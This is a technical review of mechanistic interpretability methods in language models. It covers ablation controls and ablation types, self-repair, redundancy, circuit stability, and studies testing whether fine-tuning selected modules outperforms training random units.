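A search through enough units will find some that seem relevant only by chance. If one irrelevant neuron in a thousand passes a selection test by chance, about 459 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B will pass it. These chance results won't carry over to new questions, so the ablation test needs questions that weren't used for selection. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used 1,000 examples of each of six tasks to find the circuit for the task, then removed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

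Even new questions are an easy test if they have the same format as the prompts used to find the module. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. A team that found an arithmetic module with prompts like "86 + 15 =" should therefore also test it on word problems.

Removing almost anything from a network costs some accuracy, so the module needs a matched random control. Li and Subramani draw theirs from outside the circuit, with the same number of units of each type, and define

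$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control} - \text{accuracy without the module}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If the model scores 80% intact, 78% without the control and 50% without the module, necessity is (78 − 50) / 80 = 0.35. Comparing against the control sometimes reverses the conclusion that a module is necessary. In one set of experiments, largely the same heads and MLP layers recurred across most examples of a Boolean logic task, but removing them did little more damage than removing the control.

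Matching the number and type of units may not be enough. The control should also come from the same layers and, as with the ICA networks and the language units, have similarly large activations.

### What to put in the module's place

Later layers still receive a value from an ablated unit, so every ablation replaces the unit's output with another value. Zero ablation inserts 0. Mean ablation inserts the unit's average output over many inputs. Replacement ablation, also called resampling, inserts the unit's output on another input.

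Suppose a neuron helps a model judge statements, and its activation is 2.0 on a true statement and 1.0 on a matching false one. Setting it to 0 does more than remove this signal. Because 0 lies beyond the value for false statements, the model receives a stronger sign of falsehood than any false statement would give it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three kinds of ablation on one scale:

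$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation on the statement, $a'$ is its activation on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and $v$ is the inserted value. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when nothing changes, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when it is reversed. Zero ablation gives a dose of −3 for the true statement and +3 for the false one, so on the false statement it strengthens the signal it was meant to remove.

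Mean ablation would insert about 1.5 here, which is a dose of 0. But if the average over the whole dataset is 1.8, the dose on the true statement is 0.6, and more than half of the signal remains. Replacing the value with one from a random statement gives a dose of about 1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true or false. So the experimenter rarely chooses the dose, and it differs from one prompt to the next.

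Each kind of ablation can also put the model into states it never normally enters. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive method, because zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later components that the task needs. Under zero ablation, its smaller models had to keep more components to perform well.

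Mean ablation is usually less disruptive, but the mean can be just as unnatural a value. For example, a neuron whose activation is usually either 0 or 10 might never have an activation of 5. Mean ablation also preserves whatever a module contributes equally to every input, so it can miss a general-purpose role.

A replacement value taken from another text is natural by itself, but it conflicts with the rest of the network, which still carries information about the original text. It can also mislead the model, as when Han and colleagues used values from questions with the opposite answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using a constant instead, optimised to do as little damage as possible.

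A result is more convincing if it holds under two ablation methods, because no method is neutral. Li and Subramani used zero ablation, then repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

### Self-repair

Even with a good replacement value, ablation can understate what a module contributes, because later components can compensate for the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts to complete, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they calculated the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

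If later layers didn't change their output, removing a layer would lower the logit by that layer's direct effect. In many cases the logit fell by much less. When the team removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it by less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the loss. Removing a layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would then lower the logit by only about 0.6, so the layer would appear to contribute less than it does.

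In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, rather than whole layers, from several models and tested them on general text instead of factual prompts. They found that many later layers compensated for the missing head, an effect called self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. In some cases the correct answer's logit rose after they removed a head that supported it.

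Part of the explanation is a step that involves no other head or neuron. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure $S$ of its overall size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the size falls to $S'$, and only this rescaling responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

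where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a head with a direct effect of 0.5, a logit of 15 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The model loses less than half of what the head contributed, although the stream shrank by only about 2%. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. It also explains how zero ablation of a helpful head in a model's last layer could raise the correct logit.

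Researchers disagree about what causes the rest of the compensation. Some think it comes from backup components that do nothing until the main component fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components are active all along. Suppose a module adds 5 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, leaving 3. If the module is ablated, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. A backup could produce the same drop, but here no other component has taken over the module's job.

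Partly removing the signal can distinguish the accounts. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough, whereas a standing counterweight should change in proportion to how much of the signal is removed. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They weakened the signal in the one or two neurons that carried over half of the verdict and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and similar small units. The contributions of 68 changed measurably and roughly linearly with the amount removed, and 52 of these 68 opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted to three amounts also predicted the responses to two amounts in between fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

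This is good evidence for counterweights in one task, but weaker evidence about how common they are, because the team picked units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. On either account, ablation measures how much worse the model performs without a module, which can be far less than what the module contributes when present.

### Redundancy

Redundancy similarly makes important components look dispensable when they are removed one at a time, as with the six neurons that make a vowel follow "an".

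Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that three attention heads supply most of GPT-2's preference for the right name in the sentences about Mary and John. That preference is 2.57 logits in the intact model, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

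Testing every combination is infeasible, since the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B alone form about 105 billion pairs. Gong and colleagues start from a group the researcher has already found. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the group in place and once without it, and look for heads whose removal has a larger effect when the group is absent. This takes only a few runs per head. The method ranked a known backup head above another head chosen at random 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

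For an unusually strict control, they also drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and selected the 16 that best matched the original three in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets exposed the backups no better than chance, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much removing them disrupts the model.

A module that fails the test of necessity may be part of a larger one. Before discarding it, a researcher can search for units that become important when it is removed, then remove them together with the module. This larger group needs its own control, a random group of the same size, because removing more units does more damage even when they are chosen at random.

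### Sufficiency

A sufficiency test can reveal a redundant module that a necessity test misses, because it removes the module's backups and keeps the module. But the result depends heavily on what else the test keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for the connections that small Pythia models need to copy a sequence. Given "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model has to predict "D".

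When the researchers tested only the selected connections, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower than when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, which is the more common practice. Someone who follows the common practice may credit a module with results that depend on other connections. The researchers also note that many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency.

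### Specificity in both directions

Neuropsychologists have long used the effects of brain damage to tell mental functions apart. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, defines a dissociation as damage that impairs function A but not function B. A double dissociation also requires that damage elsewhere impair B but not A. In the standard example, described in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

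If damaging a module hurts arithmetic more than translation, the reason may be that arithmetic is easier to disrupt. If arithmetic needs every digit right while translation tolerates small errors, almost any damage will hurt arithmetic more. Finding a second module whose damage hurts translation but spares arithmetic rules out this explanation.

The table shows five possible results for a module labelled "arithmetic". The figures are invented. Each cell gives two losses in accuracy, in percentage points, the first from removing the module and the second from removing its random control instead.

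| Case | Arithmetic | Translation | Grammar | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | Supports the label |
| 2 | 30 / 28 | 27 / 29 | 31 / 30 | No evidence for the module, since random units do as much damage |
| 3 | 30 / 2 | 28 / 2 | 33 / 1 | Necessary but general-purpose |
| 4 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 | Undecided: irrelevant, or hidden by self-repair or redundancy |
| 5 | 12 / 2 | 30 / 3 | 2 / 1 | Wrong or incomplete label, since translation suffers more |

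A test on arithmetic alone, without a control, would show the same 30-point loss in the first three cases. Even in the first case, the loss could occur because arithmetic is easily disrupted, unless testing a translation module shows the opposite pattern. In case 5, the module might handle something that both tasks use, such as copying numbers from the question.

Li and Subramani controlled for fragility by keeping the task fixed. They removed the task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared the damage. When circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP layers, removing the task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage than removing the others if one search method had found the circuits, and 5.4 points more if another had. Both results are close to case 3. For circuits of single neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points, which fits Han and colleagues'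 finding that removing neurons does more damage within their own domain.

The neuron circuits had a different weakness, which was that they varied widely between questions from the same task. For each question, the team listed the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution. With either search method, neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's questions made up less than 5% of a typical list. For heads and MLP layers, the share was at least 78%. A module of recurring neurons can thus be specific to a task and still leave out most of the neurons that matter on any one question. Features from sparse autoencoders were little more consistent in the one model where the team tried them.

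### The microprocessor objection

Even a clean dissociation can support the wrong label. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a system whose workings are fully known. They simulated the 3,510-transistor chip of an early Atari games console and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. Then they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

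Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two games. Transistors on this chip perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. A game fails because its program depends on the disabled operation. By the logic of lesion studies, though, a transistor is a "Donkey Kong transistor" if disabling it stops only Donkey Kong. Similarly, a module that a model needs to pass a translation test might only close quotation marks.

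The objection is correct about what necessity can prove, but it is weaker when the test covers many tasks. Three games allow only eight patterns of success and failure, which thousands of transistors with different jobs have to share, whereas 46 tasks allow about 70 trillion. Each added task can rule out some remaining roles if it uses different operations from the others. For example, a researcher who tested the 28 Llama neurons from Sheridan Feucht and co-workers only on months and weekdays would label them "calendar" and miss their role in addition.

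*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies of the brain on similar grounds. It argues that their main achievement has been to identify the components of mental functions, which doesn't require each component to have its own brain area. Jonas and Kording also say their experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. This is hard to arrange in a brain but fairly easy in a language model, where a researcher can write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.

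Knowing which tasks fail does not explain how the module works. Jonas and Kording consider localisation only a very early step towards understanding. A label such as "addition" is better supported if researchers can also change the module's activations and predict which wrong sum the model will give.

### Whether another search finds the same module

A module is a poor basis for a map if it appears with one random sample of questions but not with the next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) compare finding a circuit to estimating a quantity from a sample. Using GPT-2 and two Llama models with a billion parameters, they drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original one, and also varied the wording, the altered inputs and the search settings. Small changes often produced very different circuits. In GPT-2, the effect of a single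 connection varied widely from sentence to sentence even when measured exactly, without gradient estimates, so better approximations alone would not remove the problem. The researchers recommend routinely resampling and publishing the stability of every circuit.

The circuit found for a behaviour can depend on the random sample used in the search. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searched Gemma 2 2B twice with different random samples, and the two circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 for one behaviour and 0.77 for another. Changing the search method can have a much larger effect. In Li and Subramani's study, it changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Their two methods found circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

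Some newer methods are more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* presents one that varies less between samples and matches the model's behaviour about as well as the standard method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) ran its procedure 40 times for each of 100 image classes and found an average overlap of 0.97, though this was for image classifiers, not language models. Stability doesn't make a circuit unique, however, because a method could return the same one of several equally good circuits every time.

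Circuits made of different parts can also do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common, rare or in between in the training data and repeating each search three times. When they tested each circuit on the other kinds of token, they found no reliable sign of specialisation by frequency, even though the circuits had looked specialised and one could easily have been labelled "copying rare words". In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

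To check that the test could detect a real difference, they trained small models on a task with two rules that used different components. In these models, the same procedure showed that the circuits differed in what they did as well as in which components they contained. The negative result for copying is therefore evidence against specialisation, although it doesn't rule it out in finer units such as features.

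Low overlap between two searches suggests that the exact list of units may be unreliable, but a researcher needs to swap the modules between tasks to find out whether their functions differ. If the exact list matters, as it does when an engineer is choosing which weights to unfreeze, it is safer to keep only the units that recur in most searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing this with connections.

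### A second team's labels

Two teams can agree on the units and still disagree about what they do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of the network could do this perfectly on their own, and a single part often had several valid interpretations. For instance, "either input but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" describe different steps with the same result. Large models are too big to search this completely, but their size doesn't make a unique interpretation more likely.

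A label from one source, whether a person or a language model, is weak evidence of what a module does. Yu et al. and Shilov et al. each relied on a single language model to name their groups. A second team could name the modules without seeing the first team's labels, but similar wording would prove little if both teams had looked at the same texts. A more informative test would be to give the second team the original labels and the shuffled ablation results, and ask it to match them. With ten modules, guessing gets one match right on average. If the team does no better than that, the labels do not predict what the modules do.

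## Adding a skill by training only a chosen module

A module can be a poor choice for training even when every test confirms its label. In the studies that included a random control, training random units worked about as well as training the chosen ones.

### Training with a gradient mask

An engineer first selects a module and builds a mask, which has a 1 for every weight in the module and a 0 for every other weight. Each training step then multiplies the gradient by the mask:

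$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla L(\theta_t)\big)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the model's weights at step $t$, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the error, $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $m$ is the mask. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying element by element, so a weight with a 0 in the mask does not change. For a module of MLP neurons, the mask has 1s in each neuron's two rows and one column.

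Freezing the other modules by masking their gradients can spoil the experiment, because AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, shrinks every weight slightly at each step even when its gradient is zero. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a typical weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks every weight by a millionth of its value, so 10,000 steps would shrink the supposedly frozen weights by about 1%. It is safer to mask the finished update, which includes this shrinkage.

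Masking saves memory because the optimiser stores two extra numbers for each weight it trains. It saves less computation because the backward pass still runs through the frozen later layers to reach a module in an early layer.

After training, the engineer measures the gain on the target skill and the loss on others. A method can avoid losses simply by learning little, so a fair comparison is between losses at equal gains. Suppose training a module raises arithmetic by 4 points and lowers translation by 1, while training all the weights raises arithmetic by 10 and lowers translation by 3. Training the module led to a smaller loss, but full training might also have lowered translation by only about 1 point if the engineer had stopped it after a gain of 4.

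### The direct test of a functional map

To build their map of weight matrices, Bhandari and colleagues started with 53 skills from cognitive science in four categories: memory and attention, executive functions such as planning, language, and social cognition. They took up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, list the skills each question requires.

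Next, they pruned Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model in the Llama family, separately for each dataset. Pruning removed the weights with the smallest estimated effect on that dataset. The importance of matrix $k$ for dataset $j$ was

$$b_{jk} = \big(1 - |\Delta \mathrm{acc}_j|\big) \times \frac{\text{weights of matrix } k \text{ that survive}}{\text{all weights of matrix } k}$$

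where $\Delta \mathrm{acc}_j$ is the change in accuracy caused by pruning. To link a skill to a matrix, the team multiplied this importance by the number of the dataset's questions that require the skill, and added up the products over all datasets. Two matrices had a strong connection if they had strong links to the same skills. The team ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times on these connections and combined the runs into one set of communities.

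For fine-tuning, the team matched each community with datasets that require a similar mix of skills. It then trained either the community, a random set of the same size, or all the matrices in the map for five passes over the data. It built the random set by replacing each matrix in the community with one of the same type from outside the community, one or two layers away. For example, the query matrix from layer 12 might replace the one from layer 10.

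Training everything gave the highest accuracy for all three models, and training only the communities did no better than training only the random sets. This was true whether the pruning removed whole blocks, such as attention heads, or channels that run through several layers.

Bhandari and colleagues interpret the larger weight changes in the communities as greater sensitivity, arguing that with a fixed learning rate, larger changes reflect larger gradients. But they trained with AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so larger gradients need not produce larger steps. The communities' gradients may instead have pointed in a more consistent direction. The larger weight changes did not make the model more accurate.

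The tie is less informative than it looks. The team used a validation set of 100 questions. If each accuracy rests on those 100 questions, its standard error near 50% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The difference between two such accuracies would have a standard error of about 7 points if their errors were independent, and somewhat less if both models answered the same questions. An advantage of 3 points on one dataset could easily go unnoticed. The same pattern across three models and many datasets makes a large advantage unlikely, but not a small one.

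The random sets may also have been too similar to the communities. Neighbouring layers often have related functions, so a random matrix one layer away could share some of the community's function. The tie would then mean that the map is not accurate to within a layer or two, but location might still matter on a larger scale. A random set spread over the whole model could be too different from the communities, since early and late layers may differ in how easily they learn. Using both kinds of control would help.

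All conditions also used the same learning rate. A small set of weights may need larger steps than the full model to reach its best result, which could explain part of the advantage of training everything. Bhandari and colleagues report only accuracy on the matching datasets and the size of the weight changes, not performance on other skills, so their study does not test whether training a module protects the rest of the model.

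### Why this map did not match human categories

Bhandari and colleagues also grouped the skills by linking those that depended on the same matrices. These groups' agreement with the four human categories was close to chance, with an adjusted Rand index between about −0.05 and 0.08. Han and colleagues found an index of 0.78 for tasks grouped by shared neurons.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the map links skills to matrices. Suppose GPT-3.5 lists "reasoning" for 90 questions in a mathematics dataset and 80 in a social one, and lists "empathy" for 5 and 60. Matrix A keeps 80% of its weights after pruning for mathematics and 70% after pruning for the social dataset, while matrix B keeps 60% and 75%. Leaving out the accuracy term, the links are:

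| Skill | Link to matrix A | Link to matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 90 × 0.80 + 80 × 0.70 = 128 | 90 × 0.60 + 80 × 0.75 = 114 |
| Empathy | 5 × 0.80 + 60 × 0.70 = 46 | 5 × 0.60 + 60 × 0.75 = 48 |

The largest differences in the table arise because GPT-3.5 lists reasoning more often. If we correct for that, matrix A gets 53% of reasoning's total link and 49% of empathy's, which leaves little contrast for an algorithm to find. Skills that GPT-3.5 tends to list for the same questions will also get similar links, whatever happens inside the model being mapped.

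Some of the skills, such as echoic memory (the brief memory of a sound) and visual processing speed, are a poor fit for a language model. Others, such as working memory and reasoning, are needed for almost any exam question. Han and colleagues' paired questions cancel out much of what all tasks share.

The size of the units also matters, since a map of whole matrices may not separate skills that use different neurons in the same matrix. Han and colleagues also studied much larger models and set their algorithm to form four groups. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to tell which matters most.

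A statistical test found different mixes of skills in different communities of matrices, so the map contains some information. But it hardly separates the skills, which makes it a weak basis for targeted training. Its failure does not rule out success with a map of neurons.

### Locating a skill after fine-tuning

Some older work on smaller models seems more favourable. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the weights in which fine-tuning stores a new skill. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with about 100 million parameters, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. They then copied some of the fine-tuned weights into the original model, which they call grafting:

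$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = m \odot \theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1 - m) \odot \theta_{\text{original}}$$

An optimiser searched for a small mask $m$ that kept the grafted model accurate. With the larger training sets, grafting 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) retained at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. Random regions of this size did much worse, as did regions made up of the weights that had changed most. The poor results from the most-changed weights are another reason not to treat the large weight changes in Bhandari and colleagues' communities as a sign of learning.

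The team also reset the model and trained only the weights in the region. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 88.0% for training every weight. This shows that a model can learn a simple task when only a tiny, well-chosen region is trained. But BitFit, which trains only the model's bias terms (constants added to its calculations) without searching for a skill, reached 87.8%. On all four tasks in the comparison, BitFit was slightly more accurate than training the region, though it trained ten times as many weights.

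Training only the region gave better calibration, meaning that the model's confidence more closely matched how often it was right. On the same test, the calibration error was 2.0 for the region, 8.1 for BitFit and 10.2 for full fine-tuning. So the choice of which weights to train can affect how a model learns even when it makes little difference to accuracy.

However, finding the region requires a model that has already learned the task, and an engineer who has such a model no longer needs a map to train it. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether one could find the region from the original model alone. Their result also depends on the optimiser. When they used AdamW on a single task, no small region preserved the skill unless they added a penalty for changing the weights.

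The regions were most useful for learning several tasks in sequence. Ordinary training on question answering, then news topics, then sentiment lowered accuracy on question answering from 88.0% to 67.5%. When each task could change only the weights in its own region that no earlier task had used, accuracy on question answering ended at 86.5%. The method needs the task's identity at test time, because it resets the weights that later tasks changed. Separate random regions would also prevent overwriting, so this experiment is stronger evidence for keeping tasks apart than for choosing the right region for each.

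*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) also uses a preliminary fine-tuning run, but uses it to choose whole layers. The method then adds new capacity to the layers whose weights changed most in that run. Expanding 9 or 10 layers worked as well as expanding all of them and cut the trainable parameters from about 60% of the model's size to 30%. This comparison doesn't show whether a different set of 9 or 10 layers would have worked just as well.

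### Strengthening a circuit for mathematics

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, also chose units before training, but for a more demanding skill, solving word problems. A model often solves a word problem on one attempt and fails on another, so it evidently has some of the necessary ability. They try to strengthen the units that favour the correct solution.

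The researchers first find the token at which a solution goes wrong. They feed the model longer and longer opening portions of one solution, letting it finish the problem each time, until the final answer flips. In one problem, a class has 67 pupils, of whom 38 are girls, and 6 girls are absent. After the words "6 girls were absent, but", the model reaches the right answer if it continues with "the" and a wrong one if it continues with "no".

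They then search for attention heads and MLP neurons that would raise the right token's score if their output were doubled. Finally, they train only these units for 50 steps to prefer the right token. For training, this test seems a better way to choose units than ablation, because it measures the effect of strengthening a unit.

The team also trained the models on the same pairs of tokens without a mask. The table gives accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems.

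| Model | Original | Selected units only | Without a mask | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |

Training between 0.17% and 1.59% of the units raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points. Training without the mask did about as well, so most of the gain comes from the choice of tokens. A simpler method of choosing tokens, which takes the first word where two solutions differ, gave smaller gains in every model.

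The mask did not clearly protect other skills either. The team tested the models on exam questions in science and the humanities, general trivia and common misconceptions. With the better choice of tokens, no score fell by more than 0.6 points, with or without the mask. With the simpler choice, Gemma 2 9B's trivia score fell by 4.0 points without the mask and 0.4 with it, but no other model showed a gap that large. Fifty training steps may be too few to cause much forgetting.

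The comparison with LoRA is harder to interpret because the LoRA models were trained on a different and larger set of examples. The experiments also do not include a random mask, so they cannot show that the selected units were better than others. The training and test problems came from the same 100 templates with different details, so part of the gain could reflect familiarity with those templates rather than better mathematical reasoning in general.

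### Training language-specific neurons

If any modules were easy to train separately, we might expect them to be the neurons for individual languages, because a model has to handle each language's vocabulary and grammar. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. One of their two ways of finding the neurons uses entropy:

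$$H = -\sum_{l} p_l \ln p_l$$

$p_l$ is the probability that a neuron is active on text in language $l$, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the languages. Low entropy indicates a language-specific neuron. For example, a neuron that is active 40% of the time in Vietnamese and 1% of the time in each of six other languages has an entropy of 0.62, while a neuron that is equally active in all seven has an entropy of 1.95.

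The researchers trained the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in other languages. Without neuron training, Llama's accuracy was 80.5% in Vietnamese, 75.0% in Hindi and 70.0% in Urdu. Training the neurons for English, the target language or both gave 80.1% to 80.2% in Vietnamese, 74.9% in Hindi and 69.8% to 70.0% in Urdu. Training randomly chosen neurons gave similar results.

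This is fair evidence against a shortcut for transferring a skill between languages, but we can conclude little from it about learning a language from text in that language. Neurons selected because they respond to Vietnamese are mostly inactive on English sentences, and an inactive neuron receives almost no gradient, so the English examples could hardly train them. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers in every condition, and they suggest that this was enough to learn the task. Any difference between the two sets of neurons would have been hard to see.

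Other uses of language neurons have been more successful. Mondal and colleagues cite LANDeRMT, a 2024 method that improves translation quality by fine-tuning language-aware neurons. In response to the negative result, *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) uses the overlap in neurons between languages to choose a helpful bridge language for the prompt, without training the neurons.

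### The small set of weights that reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning, widely used to improve reasoning, trains a model on its own answers by rewarding the better ones. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten publicly released models before and after this training. Training could change every weight, but 68.5% to 96.0% of them stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

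The researchers then repeated two training runs from the start, using a mask to update only the weights that had changed the first time. In one run, average accuracy on mathematics problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% when training all the weights. In the other, which used a different algorithm and a mix of reasoning tests, average accuracy was 41.9%, compared with 40.3%. The two versions of each model also ended up with nearly identical weights, so the mask had included almost all the weights that mattered in the original training.

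This shows that changing a small part of a model can be enough for learning, but it is not evidence for functional modules. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices in similar proportions, so no layer or type of matrix stood out. Two runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with about 60% overlap compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also found more overlap than chance between runs with different data and algorithms. If different tasks largely change the same weights, those weights may be generally easy to change rather than specific to a particular skill.

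Some of the sparsity may come from rounding. The researchers counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and the models store their weights in a low-precision 16-bit format. Near 0.02, the values this format can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases most smaller changes. Reinforcement learning might adjust far more weights than the comparison shows. The mask also comes from a completed training run, like the regions that Panigrahi and colleagues found, so an engineer could not have used it to plan that run.

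### Matched controls in 2026

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes the kind of control that Prakash and colleagues lacked. In the experiment it describes in most detail, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 500 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They trained either the 30% of parameters that a circuit-finding method ranked highest, a random 30%, or the whole model.

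Averaged over 16 combinations of method and model, the circuit's accuracy was 0.1 points below that of the random set. The circuit's largest lead over the random set was 3 points. With 300 test questions, the standard error of one accuracy near 50% is 2.9 points, so a lead that large is likely to occur by chance among 16 comparisons.

The researchers also measured damage to the rest of the model, using perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better). The original model scored 11.05. Perplexity rose to between 12.0 and 14.1 after training a circuit, between 11.7 and 13.9 after training a random set, and between 14.2 and 22.0 after training everything. So freezing most of the model protected it, but it made no visible difference which part they froze.

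A 30% mask is large, so even a random set of that size would contain about 30% of the circuit. The original model also answered only 41.3% of the questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing between yes and no. It may have failed to give answers in the required form, and learning that form probably does not require any particular module. A smaller mask and a harder skill would make a better test.

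*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) varied the size of the selected set from 500 to 4,000 components. On one measure of accuracy, localized sets scored between 0.71 and 0.76 and random sets between 0.72 and 0.75. Localized sets had no clear advantage over random ones, even at the smallest sizes. At 3,000 to 3,500 components, which the researchers consider the best range, the localized set included nearly 80% of the available components, so training it was almost the same as training all of them.

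*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) proposes training only "keystone" neurons, which have an unusually large influence on many tasks. It hypothesizes that this can improve one task while preserving performance on others better than full training does. This approach is nearly the opposite of training a module with a single function, and it would need the same random control to show that the choice of neurons matters.

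### Why the place of use can be a poor place to learn

The exact units matter a great deal when a model uses a skill. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a core of connections across one small model's copying circuits that copied sequences with 61.8% accuracy on its own. Random sets with the same number of connections scored less than 0.1%. But in fine-tuning, training randomly chosen units has worked as well as training selected ones. A simple calculation shows how both findings can be true.

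Suppose a skill depends on two weights, $a$ and $b$, that act one after the other, and the model's score on the task is

$$S = a \times b, \qquad a = 2, \quad b = 0.1$$

Setting either weight to zero reduces the score from 0.2 to 0, so the two weights are equally important as measured by ablation. But the gradient is 0.1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. To double the score, training would have to raise $a$ by 2 or $b$ by 0.1. A module that contained $a$ but not $b$ would therefore pass a necessity test but learn slowly.

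A unit can even be useless now and easy to train. Recall that an MLP neuron adds $a_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where $a_i$ is its activation and $d_i$ is its column in the down matrix. If $v$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the stream, then

$$\text{estimated effect of removal} = -a_i\,(d_i \cdot v), \qquad \text{gradient for } d_i = a_i v$$

When $d_i$ is zero, removing the neuron has no effect, but its gradient does not depend on $d_i$ and can be as large as any other neuron's. LoRA uses this property by design. An adapter normally starts with one of its two matrices set to zero, so it contributes nothing at first but can still learn quickly. *Navigating by Old Maps* similarly argues that in real circuits, components of marginal importance in the current model can become critical as training changes it.

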